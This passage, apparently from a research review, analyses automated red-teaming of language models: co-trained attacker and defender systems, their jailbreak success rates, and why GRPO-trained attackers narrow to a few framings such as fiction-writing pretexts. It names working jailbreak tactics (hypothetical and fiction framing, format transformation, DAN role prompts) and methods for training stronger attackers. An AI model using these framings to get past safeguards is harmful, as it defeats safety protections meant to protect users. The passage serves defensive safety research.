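This describes an end point, and the paper's appendix states that the theorem does not show that training reaches it. In practice it evidently doesn't, since the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts after Self-RedTeam training. "Safe" here also means safe according to the reward model. The two smaller rewards are not part of the zero-sum payoff, so the appendix reinterprets them as limits on the policies each side may use, and the guarantee covers only attackers within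 those limits.

Another gap in the proof is that it treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas a language model samples its answers. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the average payoff on each prompt is at least 0. It doesn't rule out a defender that gives an unsafe answer one time in ten and an answer worth 0.5 the other nine, since the average payoff would be 0.35.

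The theorem also implies nothing about the variety of attacks. At the equilibrium it describes, no attack can elicit an unsafe answer, so the attacker has no particular incentive to vary its attacks.

### Self-play against a fixed defender

In experiments, the Self-RedTeam paper compared self-play with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. Self-play's attacks were 17.8% more diverse on a measure that uses SBERT, a sentence-embedding model (the abstract of an earlier version gave 21.8%). The attacks from the attacker with the fixed defender became steadily less diverse, and towards the end of training it wrote about disinformation campaigns in response to unrelated requests.

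The tactic counts are more informative. GPT-4o classified the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. Against the fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number rose to 4.6, which is still a small part of the list.

Self-play's attacks also had a perplexity of 24.7 under the original model, compared with 8.6 for the other attacker's. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so the paper takes the higher value as a sign of novelty. But clumsy or garbled attacks would also have higher perplexity.

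It is less clear that training against a changing defender caused the extra variety. The self-play attacker shared its parameters with the defender, so unlike the other attacker, it was also learning to defend. This alone might have kept it from drifting as far towards a single kind of text.

In the same paper, however, self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of the three methods, less diverse even than those of the attacker with the fixed defender. This weakens the case for co-training, because a learning defender alone did not make the attacks more diverse. The attacker may need to reason about a new approach before it can find one, or the reasoning may simply add randomness before the attack begins.

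### Separate models in AdvGame and AdvGRPO

AdvGame gives each side its own parameters and drops the zero-sum reward. Paulus and colleagues worry that under a zero-sum reward the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker instead wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A judge picks the winner from each pair of outputs, because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one. When Paulus and colleagues tried GRPO with numerical scores, training was unstable.

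In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) went back to GRPO and made it work. AdvGRPO, their system, also uses two separate models. The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps, starting with the attacker, while the other stays frozen. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it is rewarded for answering them helpfully, so it cannot do well by refusing everything.

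Training follows a curriculum. The attacker first learns to write single messages against a frozen GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It can then start co-training with the defender or move on to conversations of several turns, where it reads each reply before writing the next message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both sides start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The attacker then hardly ever succeeds, and neither side has much to learn from.

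The attacker's reward has several channels, each with its own score from a judge model. The main one is

a(c + d)/200,

where a is how well the target's answer fits the harmful goal, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed it is, all out of 10. An answer with scores of 10, 8 and 6 earns 0.7, and an answer that ignores the goal earns nothing. A second channel scores the attack itself for staying on the goal, following the attacker's instructions and reading fluently. Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, which penalises them for talking themselves out of the task.

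AdvGRPO normalises each channel before adding them up. Suppose four attacks on one goal score 0, 0, 1 and 1 for success and 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 for prompt quality, and the channels are weighted 1 and 0.5. Adding first and normalising afterwards gives advantages of about −1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 1.05. The two failures get nearly the same advantage, although one is better written, because success varies much more than quality. Normalising each channel first gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the attacker can learn something even from a group in which most attacks fail.

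### How well AdvGRPO attacks and defends

The best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using several turns, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of test goals from AdvBench and 91% from HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The same model managed 59.1% and 60.0% before training. Its attacks also worked on three models that it had not trained against:

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench |
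|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3% | 86.0% |

These attackers came from the first stages of the curriculum, with GPT-4.1 frozen, so the figures show that GRPO can train a strong attacker, but not that co-training produced one. Removing a model's safety training was less effective than training it to attack. The best of the uncensored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried as attackers reached 52.5% and 55.0%.

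The defender results do come from co-training. All three systems trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender, but the papers measured success differently, and even the untrained model's scores vary considerably between them. The next table gives attack success rates (lower is better) beside the untrained model's rate from the same paper. HarmBench here includes attacks that other methods generated in advance.

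| Defender | Figures from | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Untrained | Self-RedTeam paper | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | Self-RedTeam paper | 16.1% | 48.9% | 22.2% |
| Untrained | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
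| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

AdvGame has the strongest defender overall. AdvGRPO matches it on HarmBench, though from a lower starting point, and is clearly behind on the other two benchmarks. The reported results differ most for Self-RedTeam on DAN, where Paulus and colleagues found no improvement but the Self-RedTeam paper reports a drop of more than 40%.

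Differences in measurement also affect AdvGRPO's apparent advantage over AdvGame. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender with the 7B attacker answered 95.6% of the harmless but alarming-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame. They took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, whose model scored only 82.4% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' own model started at 95.6%. Training therefore lowered AdvGame's score by 1.2 percentage points and left AdvGRPO's unchanged.

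Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGRPO one at a time, with three random seeds each. Without the curriculum, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and without separate normalisation it rose to 30.4%. The standard deviations were 16.9 and 14.9 points, so three seeds are too few to establish much. Every version trained stably, so none of these parts alone explains why GRPO worked here after failing in AdvGame.

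### The attacker still narrowed

AdvGRPO's attackers were strong but repetitive. For most goals, they presented the request as research for fiction, usually a thriller or crime novel, and varied little except the phrasing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies from work on entropy collapse, in which a policy's next-token probabilities become too concentrated on a few tokens during reinforcement learning.

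The first was an entropy bonus adapted from PISmith. It rewarded the attacker for higher entropy over the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker commits to an approach. The bonus grew when attacks were failing, shrank when they succeeded, and switched off once average entropy was high enough. It was hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but at 0.15 entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent.

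The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates which tokens in an update will raise entropy and which will lower it, then rescales the two groups so that their effects cancel out. In these runs it rescaled them only slightly, because the two effects were already nearly balanced.

To compare the remedies, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three single-turn attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks per goal from each.

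| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus slightly improved both diversity measures but lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten points. The attacker also began using documentaries, training courses and consultants as cover stories, but Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and judged these to be variations on the same idea. With OPEFO, the attacker kept writing about thrillers.

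### Why random tokens need not mean varied strategies

Each attack has one main strategy and some particular wording, so the entropy of a policy over whole attacks splits into two parts:

H(attack) = H(strategy) + H(attack | strategy).

An attacker that always uses one strategy, with 1,024 equally likely wordings, has 10 bits of entropy, with 0 from the choice of strategy and 10 from the wording. An attacker with four equally likely strategies, and 256 equally likely wordings for each, also has 10 bits, with 2 from strategy and 8 from wording. Both attackers therefore receive the same bonus for total entropy.

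The reward then determines which part grows. A policy that maximises its success rate plus β times its entropy gives each attack a probability proportional to e^(success/β). Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time in any wording and another 60% of the time, with equally many wordings for each, and let β be 0.1. The better strategy is then e³, or about 20, times as likely and accounts for 95% of attacks, while its wordings are all equally likely. The attacker can vary its wording without losing any successes, but it succeeds less often if it switches to the other strategy. AdvGRPO's bonus applies only to the first few tokens, but it has the same problem, since many different openings can lead into the same cover story.

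GRPO probably makes this worse because it learns by comparing attempts at the same goal. If 5% of attacks use a second strategy, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts won't include it. In those groups, the update compares only different wordings of the first strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a signal that refers directly to strategies, such as a reward for novel ones or an instruction to use a particular one.

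### Is the narrow attacker to blame for DAN?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their defender may have remained weak on DAN because the attacker used a narrow range of attacks. This is reasonable, since a DAN prompt orders the model to become a character without rules, which does not look much like a request for help with a novel. Switching from the 7B to the 14B attacker cut WildJailbreak's success rate by a third but hardly changed DAN's, as one would expect if the larger attacker were mainly better at the same few framings.

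But they did not test it. The diversity measurements come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so they do not show how varied the attacks this defender trained on were.

The other systems give the hypothesis little support. Self-RedTeam had the more varied attacker, but its own paper reports a final attack success rate of 22.2% on DAN, hardly better than AdvGRPO's 24.0%. AdvGame did very well on DAN with Qwen2.5-7B, but with Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the success rate only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while the rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%. DAN seems to be hard for co-trained defenders in general.

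One result points the other way. In self-play on the 14B Qwen model, adding private reasoning made attacks more diverse and lowered DAN's success rate from 8.2% to 4.0%. But the defender also reasons privately in that version, so it may just have become better at defending.

A proper test would train copies of one defender against two attackers with similar success rates, one varied and one narrow.

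### Two claims about diversity

Where their experiments overlap, Self-RedTeam and the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues agree: both found that an attacker's range of attacks narrows sharply when it trains against a frozen target. Self-RedTeam also found that attacks stayed diverse under co-training, while Bullwinkel and colleagues write that GRPO tends to collapse diversity. The two papers measured different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

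The claims about co-training differ, and only the Self-RedTeam paper compared co-training with a fixed defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared entropy remedies with one another, all against the same frozen target. Other differences, including the learning algorithm, the shared parameters and the private reasoning, could also matter.

The embedding scores are not comparable either, because AdvGRPO reports an average distance between attacks on the same goal, while Self-RedTeam reports a percentage gain over another attacker on a different set of requests. AdvGRPO's entropy bonus raised embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34, a gain of 13%, but a reader of the attacks still found the same basic strategy. Self-RedTeam's 17.8% gain could in principle be just as superficial, so the case that its attacks are varied depends mostly on the tactic counts.

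To settle this, someone could use the same 35-tactic list to count the tactics in attacks from AdvGRPO's co-training runs and in those from an attacker trained against a frozen copy of the same defender. If co-training more than doubled the effective number of tactics there too, even with separate parameters and GRPO, the changing defender would be the most likely cause.

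## Two 2026 experiments that trace how an attacker narrows

Chris Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* makes a similar comparison, running a GRPO attacker against a defender that learns and against a frozen one. The attacker and defender have separate parameters, and the paper relies more on embedding distances than on tactic counts. It follows an earlier study by Tava, who works at Microsoft and is the sole author of both. The earlier study found that the narrowing reported by Bullwinkel and colleagues recurred in a new experiment, and the follow-up looked for the cause.

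### The set-up

Both studies train Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. They use the loop from the opening section, with 16 attacks on each of 96 AdvBench behaviours, and reward the attacker only for success. Each pass through the loop, called an iteration, ends with one attacker update. A classifier built for HarmBench judges the defender's answers. The attacker's prompt contains no strategies or examples, so any preference for one approach must come from the model or its training.

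After every two attacker updates, the defender gets one. It learns to prefer a short refusal over each harmful answer that an attack obtained, and it trains on harmless requests so it doesn't start refusing everything. A full run has 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

To measure variety, Tava uses 26 other AdvBench behaviours, on which the attacker never trains. After each update the attacker writes eight attacks on each of them. Let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the valid attacks on behaviour b after u updates. (A valid attack has at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and does not open with a refusal.) Attack diversity retention is then

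ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the behaviours that have at least two valid attacks before and after training. A retention of 1 means that attacks on the same behaviour are as far apart as they were before training. A retention of 0.75 means that a quarter of the distance has gone, and Tava chose this in advance as the threshold for calling an attacker less diverse. The judge scores these attacks against the untrained defender, so a rise in their success comes from the attacker alone.

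### Why a working attack can lose ground

Suppose eight of the 16 attacks on one behaviour use framing A and three of those succeed, while the other eight use framing B and one of those succeeds. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. In GRPO, an attack's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.732

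failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.577

The totals for the two framings are

A: 3 × 1.732 − 5 × 0.577 = +2.31

B: 1 × 1.732 − 7 × 0.577 = −2.31.

The update applies an attack's advantage to every token in it. This makes the specific wording of the successful B attack more probable. But the words that set up framing B appear in all eight B attacks, and on balance the update makes them less probable because framing B, although it can work, works less often than A.

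More generally, if a framing accounts for n of the attacks and succeeds at rate s, its total expected advantage is n(s − mean)/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. The framing gains only if its success rate is above the group's average, which rises as the attacker improves. Suppose A now accounts for 15 of the 16 attacks, with the same success rates as before. The average is then about 36%, and the expected advantage is only +0.03 for an A attack and −0.49 for a B attack. Late in training, a typical attack that uses one of the remaining alternatives is therefore discouraged much more strongly than one that uses the dominant framing is reinforced.

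Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the advantage at any success rate p as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. The figures above are for p = 0.25. If only one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. A weak attacker therefore learns a lot from its few early successes, and a framing that happens to succeed early gets a head start. If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so training would not favor either of two framings that both always worked.

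### How far the narrowing would go

Most reinforcement learning for language models includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model before this training. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the best policy under this penalty when a model first picks a method of solving a problem and then succeeds at a fixed rate for that method. Applied to attack strategies, the result is

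p(k) ∝ p₀(k) × e^(r(k)/β),

where p₀(k) is the base model's probability of using strategy k and r(k) is the strategy's success rate. This resembles the earlier formula for an entropy bonus, but it starts from the base model's habits instead of an even spread.

If two strategies have equal starting probabilities and success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, then with β = 0.1 the better one becomes e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other, a split of 73 to 27. With β = 0.01, it becomes e¹⁰ times as likely, and the other strategy appears about once in 22,000 attacks.

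GRPO makes the split more extreme than β suggests because it divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation. For yes-or-no rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the rewards' weight relative to the penalty. Mroueh shows that this weight also changes during training, because the standard deviation depends on the current success rate. In the example with β = 0.1, the split becomes roughly 88 to 12. With the β = 0.005 used in Tava's experiments, a one-percentage-point difference between two strategies that each work about half the time would produce a split of 98 to 2, if training ran long enough to reach the optimum.

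The formula depends heavily on the assumption that each strategy's success rate is fixed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a policy that can change the probability of every text, where each text either works or does not. As β approaches zero, the best policy is the base model restricted to the texts that work. If 60% of A texts and 50% of B texts work, and the base model used A and B equally, the final split is 0.6 to 0.5, or about 55 to 45. The policy keeps both strategies because it can drop the failing texts within each one.

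In theory, this second ideal seems to suit Tava's experiments better, because the defender always gives its most probable answer, so a given text either works against a given defender or doesn't. But to reach the ideal, the attacker must learn exactly which texts work, and Dymetman argues that a real model usually can't represent the resulting distribution. Memorising one successful text is much easier. With a small β, training favours any gain in success over staying close to the base model's mix, so it drives the model towards a few reliable texts.

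Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, which are correct when the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't check the last symbol against the first. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single symbol together had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. The model also collapsed at small β in a version where it could have represented the ideal mix, because gradient training led it to a different distribution. Dymetman acknowledges that the general argument is qualitative. A language model is also far more flexible than this toy model. But the example does show that a reward for success can produce a narrow policy even when its optimum isn't narrow.

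Unequal success rates are not even necessary for one strategy to gain on another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse simple gradient training on expected reward, where each outcome has one adjustable score. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B),

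where a is how far an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose strategies A and B both succeed 60% of the time and C never succeeds, and the attacker uses them for 40%, 20% and 40% of its attacks. The average success rate is 36%, so A and B both have a = 0.24. The rate is 0.4 × 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, and A pulls ahead of B simply because it was already more common.

The penalty formula gives a stable mix whenever β is above zero, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the regularisation. In this example the effect also weakens as C disappears, because A and B then both succeed at close to the average rate. But the effect could still explain why two equally good exploits don't stay equally common.

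### Three runs with the same decline

Tava's first study consists of three runs with different random seeds. Every four rounds, Tava drew an extra set of test attacks and checked whether diversity had fallen below the threshold.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
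| Behaviours on which the first attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

By the end, all three attackers had lost more than a third of their initial diversity and become much more successful. Given eight tries, each could break the untrained defender on every test behaviour. Near-duplicates, which Tava defines as pairs of attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%. Most pairs were still below that threshold, so the attackers were not just repeating one text.

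Retention rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in Run 2, before it fell. This may be because an attacker switching from one main strategy to another uses both for a while. The main strategy did change from format transformation, which asks for the forbidden content as a translation, list or piece of code, to hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. Format transformation made up 65% of the untrained attackers' successes and hypothetical framing made up none, but over the last three updates hypothetical framing made up 63%. However, the untrained attackers had only 20 successes between them, and retention varies a lot from run to run in the first two updates, so the early rises may be mostly noise.

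The fall in retention is harder to dismiss, but Tava did not fix the end point in advance. Tava decided to stop after round 12 partly because of budget, and did so after the measurements at update 22, when the confidence intervals of all three runs lay entirely below 0.75. Retention can recover, as it did in Run 1, where it rose from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18. Stopping at a low point could therefore exaggerate the decline, so Tava treats the intervals as nominal. The co-trained run in the follow-up study used the same set-up and had a retention of 0.55 after 24 updates, so the stopping decision probably doesn't explain the result.

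Some of the fall occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer attacks look less diverse on this measure. The average attack became 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times as long in the three runs. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final retentions rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This only partly corrects for length, because nearly all the late pairs in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

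Retention is a poor measure of how many strategies an attacker uses. Runs 1 and 3 had almost identical retention, but their successful attacks were spread differently across strategies. A program matched each successful attack to the closest of seven short strategy descriptions. By the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in Run 1 and 32% in Run 3, where three other families accounted for 30%, 19% and 17%. On the entropy measure from the opening section, the effective number of families was about two in Run 1 and four in Run 3. Run 3's attacker kept several broad approaches but seems to have settled on a more uniform version of each.

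### A frozen defender and a slower attacker

Tava's second study has three arms with one run each. The defender learns as before in the co-trained arm and never changes in the frozen arm. The half-rate arm also has a learning defender but halves the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
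| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Retention at iteration 24, new set of attacks | 0.516 | 0.562 | 0.714 |
| Test attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Test attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Co-training appears to have delayed the attacker's narrowing by about six iterations. Retention first dropped below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with co-training. At iteration 12, co-training seemed to preserve diversity better, but the advantage was gone by iteration 24, when the co-trained attacker was slightly narrower on a fresh set of attacks than the one trained against the frozen defender.

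Tava planned to analyse only the first 12 iterations and extended the runs after seeing those results, so the iteration 24 results are exploratory. The extension changed the conclusion. Self-RedTeam found more varied attacks under self-play than against a fixed defender. Further training might also close that gap, as it did in Tava's runs, or the gap might be permanent.

The size of the difference at iteration 12 is uncertain. The co-trained and frozen arms had the same settings until the first defender update, which followed iteration 2, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The co-trained arm's retention of 0.891 at iteration 12 was also unusually high, since the three earlier runs with a learning defender had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The frozen arm is still 0.27 below the average of all four runs (0.763), or three times their standard deviation, but there is only one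 frozen run.

Differences in success rate also complicate the comparison, since an attacker that has learned less has had less pressure to narrow. When between 40% and 50% of test attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 at half rate, based on only a few checkpoints each. Once at least 70% succeeded, it was 0.55 with co-training and 0.51 with the frozen defender. The half-rate attacker's retention of 0.995 at iteration 12 is less impressive because only 16% of its attacks worked. At equal success, it was less diverse than the ordinary co-trained attacker.

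A more basic reason not to judge co-training by this result is that the defender seems never to have made the attacker's most-used exploit less effective than the alternatives. Each defender update took about 12 optimisation steps on at most 96 pairs of answers. The defender learned those pairs well, but during the last four iterations the attacker still succeeded in 57% to 65% of training attempts, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. More defender training might delay the narrowing for longer or prevent it.

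### Six possible causes

Tava considers six places in the loop where the narrowing could start. The table shows the status of each at the end of the study.

| Possible cause | Standing |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to block some attacks, which leaves fewer that work | Affects the timing, but narrowing occurs without it |
| Some attacks succeed more often, even against an unchanged defender | Present in every arm, source unknown |
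| The success-only reward makes the winning attacks more common | Fits the records, not tested directly |
| The limit on training examples favours certain attacks | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure falls for other reasons, such as longer attacks | Explains part of the fall |

Of the possible causes of the narrowing, the limit on training examples is the easiest to dismiss. Each update uses at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 with a nonzero advantage. If this draw caused the narrowing, the selected attacks would be less diverse than the rest, but their diversity was 0.98 to 1.01 times that of all valid attacks on the same behaviours.

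The effect of update size is less clear. The KL divergence from the base model was usually below 3, but it reached 192 and 2,562 in the frozen arm's first two updates, and the co-trained arm had smaller early spikes. The half-rate attacker had no such spikes and still lost 30% of its diversity, so narrowing doesn't require large updates. But arms with larger early spikes narrowed more, so some of the frozen arm's lead at iteration 12 may have come from its two unusually large updates rather than from the frozen defender.

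Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final retentions to 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 at half rate. Length thus explains about half of the half-rate attacker's apparent loss but much less of the others'. All these distances come from one embedding model, which also assigned the strategy labels in the first study, so the labels are not an independent check. Labels and distances can also disagree. In one of the three earlier runs, the mix of strategy families became more even during training, while the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

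Measuring word overlap alone would not have revealed the narrowing. Tava compared the sets of three-word sequences in each pair of attacks and calculated the share of sequences that appeared in only one of them. This share was about 95% at the first iteration and barely changed in any arm, even though between 83% and 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks in the last four iterations began with the same four words. A four-word opening contains only two three-word sequences, and an attack of typical length has around 50, so a pair with the same opening and otherwise different wording would still score about 98%.

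The most common opening had accounted for only 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11, but it later became dominant across many behaviours. Attacks on different behaviours also became more similar, with their average distance falling from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained arm. The attacker had not developed a specialised attack for each behaviour, which would have been a more useful kind of narrowing.

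### Why some attacks keep winning

To test whether similar attacks tend to succeed together, Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbour by embedding distance among the previous iteration's attacks on the same behaviour. From iteration 2 to iteration 12, attacks whose neighbour had succeeded were more likely to succeed, by 13.3 percentage points with co-training, 13.5 with the frozen defender and 13.8 at half rate. This difference, called the winner-neighbour advantage, stayed between 10 and 15 points over the second half of training.

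If the defender were learning to block recent winners, the advantage should shrink after each defender update. In the co-trained arm, it was 14.1 points right after an update and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within the noise. This is further evidence that the defender's updates did little to block the exploits the attacker was using.

The advantage could come from a real weakness in the defender, from something about the attacks, or from the judge. A classifier that tends to count harmless fiction as a harmful answer would reward fictional framings even if the defender never produced anything dangerous, and the attacker would be learning the classifier's bias. The same classifier judged every attack in both studies, and neither study used a human audit or a second judge. Scoring the saved attacks with another judge, or against another defender, would help distinguish these explanations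 without new training.

### From winning to taking over

The reward can cause the narrowing only if successful attacks are more alike than attacks as a whole, and training then makes attacks like them more common. The evidence consistently supports the first condition. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than all valid attacks on the same behaviours, though these comparisons come from only three attackers and are far from independent. In the three arms of the later study, the distance between successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times the distance between all valid attacks, starting with the first iteration.

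The advantages also changed as expected from the two-framing example. In the co-trained arm, attacks with the most common opening had average advantages of 0.07 to 0.28 in iterations 9 to 14, while the others averaged slightly below zero. From iteration 17, the common opening was so widespread that its average advantage was close to zero. The alternatives had average advantages of −0.12 to −0.18 up to iteration 21, even though many of them worked. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the common opening were far more frequent than the rest but succeeded only somewhat more often (62% versus 52% of the time).

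This also gives some idea of which theory fits. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic and mathematics problems, training mostly changed how often a model used each method, and some methods' success rates hardly moved. Training changed both for Tava's attacker. Against the frozen defender, the success rate of attacks with the most common opening rose from 31% in iterations 7 to 12 to 60% in the last six iterations, and that of other attacks rose from 26% to 47%. The most common opening can itself change between iterations. So the attacker learned to write better attacks of both kinds, which a theory that assumes fixed success rates does not allow for. But it also concentrated on one opening, which accounted for 80% to 92% of attacks at the end. That is far from a 55-to-45 split, and roughly what Dymetman would expect of a model with a small β.

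The evidence that winning makes a strategy more common is weaker. If it does, a strategy family over-represented among the winners in one iteration should gain share in the next. Within individual behaviours in the three earlier runs, the correlations between the two were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. In the later study, which compared whole families, they were 0.65 with co-training, 0.49 with the frozen defender and 0.30 at half rate. The labels are coarse, so they may miss a shift from one version of hypothetical framing to another. GRPO is designed to make high-advantage outputs more probable, so it would be surprising if it did not do so here. Still, Tava did not test this directly by measuring the probability of the same attacks before and after an update.

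Neither study changed the reward. All six attackers earned a point for success and nothing for variety, so neither study tested what happens without the proposed cause. A useful experiment would add a reward for variety, keep everything else the same, and check whether retention rises at the same level of success.

There is some evidence from outside red-teaming that changing the reward can help. Sinha and colleagues modified GRPO to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency within the group, so a success shared by eight attempts earns an eighth of the reward of a success that only one attempt finds. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO ended up mostly in one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four. It is easy to tell which attempts reached the same region of a grid, but harder to tell which red-team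 attacks are alike, because nearly all of the 16 texts in a group are already different. If each exact text counted as its own outcome, the modification would multiply every reward by 16, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change. The method would have to use the frequencies of strategies instead, which requires a way to recognise when two attacks use the same strategy.

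## Paying the attacker to be different, from OpenAI's 2024 method to PIPETTE

None of Tava's attackers was rewarded for variety. Researchers have tried adding such a reward since 2024, and their methods differ mainly in how they measure whether two attacks are different. That choice matters because training tends to produce the easiest change that counts as a difference.

### Novelty rewards

Ethan Perez and co-authors (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to provoke bad responses from another. They rewarded the attacker only for success, with a KL penalty to keep its attacks close to natural language. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that this reward is why such an attacker finds only a narrow range of attacks. A larger KL penalty makes the attacks more varied, but they succeed much less often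 because the penalty keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at red-teaming.

Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards. One novelty reward falls as an attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and the other falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs.

In their first experiment, a small attacker (GPT-2, with 137 million parameters) added a few words to the start of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. The curious attacker provoked toxic continuations about as often as one trained on success alone, and its attacks were more diverse. It was also more successful against models that follow instructions. But Hong and colleagues measured diversity by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two things they had rewarded, so one would expect the curious attacker to score higher.

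The record of earlier attacks affects this attacker's reward but is not part of its input. The attacker can therefore earn reward for novelty by moving from one narrow set of attacks to another during training. Hong and colleagues evaluated all the attacks generated throughout training, which can be varied even if the finished attacker produces only a narrow set.

### Goals, tests and repeated attempts

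Beutel and colleagues put much of the variety into the attacker's input, starting with a large set of goals. For prompt injection, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a few examples of each of several types of goal, such as adding a link to an answer or changing its style, and asked for 200 more. For unsafe responses, they had a language model turn each message that human red-teamers had written for an Anthropic dataset into a goal. The examples that come with these goals rarely work as attacks, but at this stage they only need to be varied.

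The language model also writes a success criterion for each goal. If the goal is to make an agent urge its user to exercise daily, a grader model checks whether the agent's answer does so, and the grader's probability of "yes" is the reward. A toxicity classifier would be useless here, since advice to exercise is a failure only when the user asked about something else.

A single attacker trains on all the goals. Its prompt contains the goal and a simple example of an attack, and it gets a higher reward if its first attempt is close to the example. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, the attacks on different goals stay different too.

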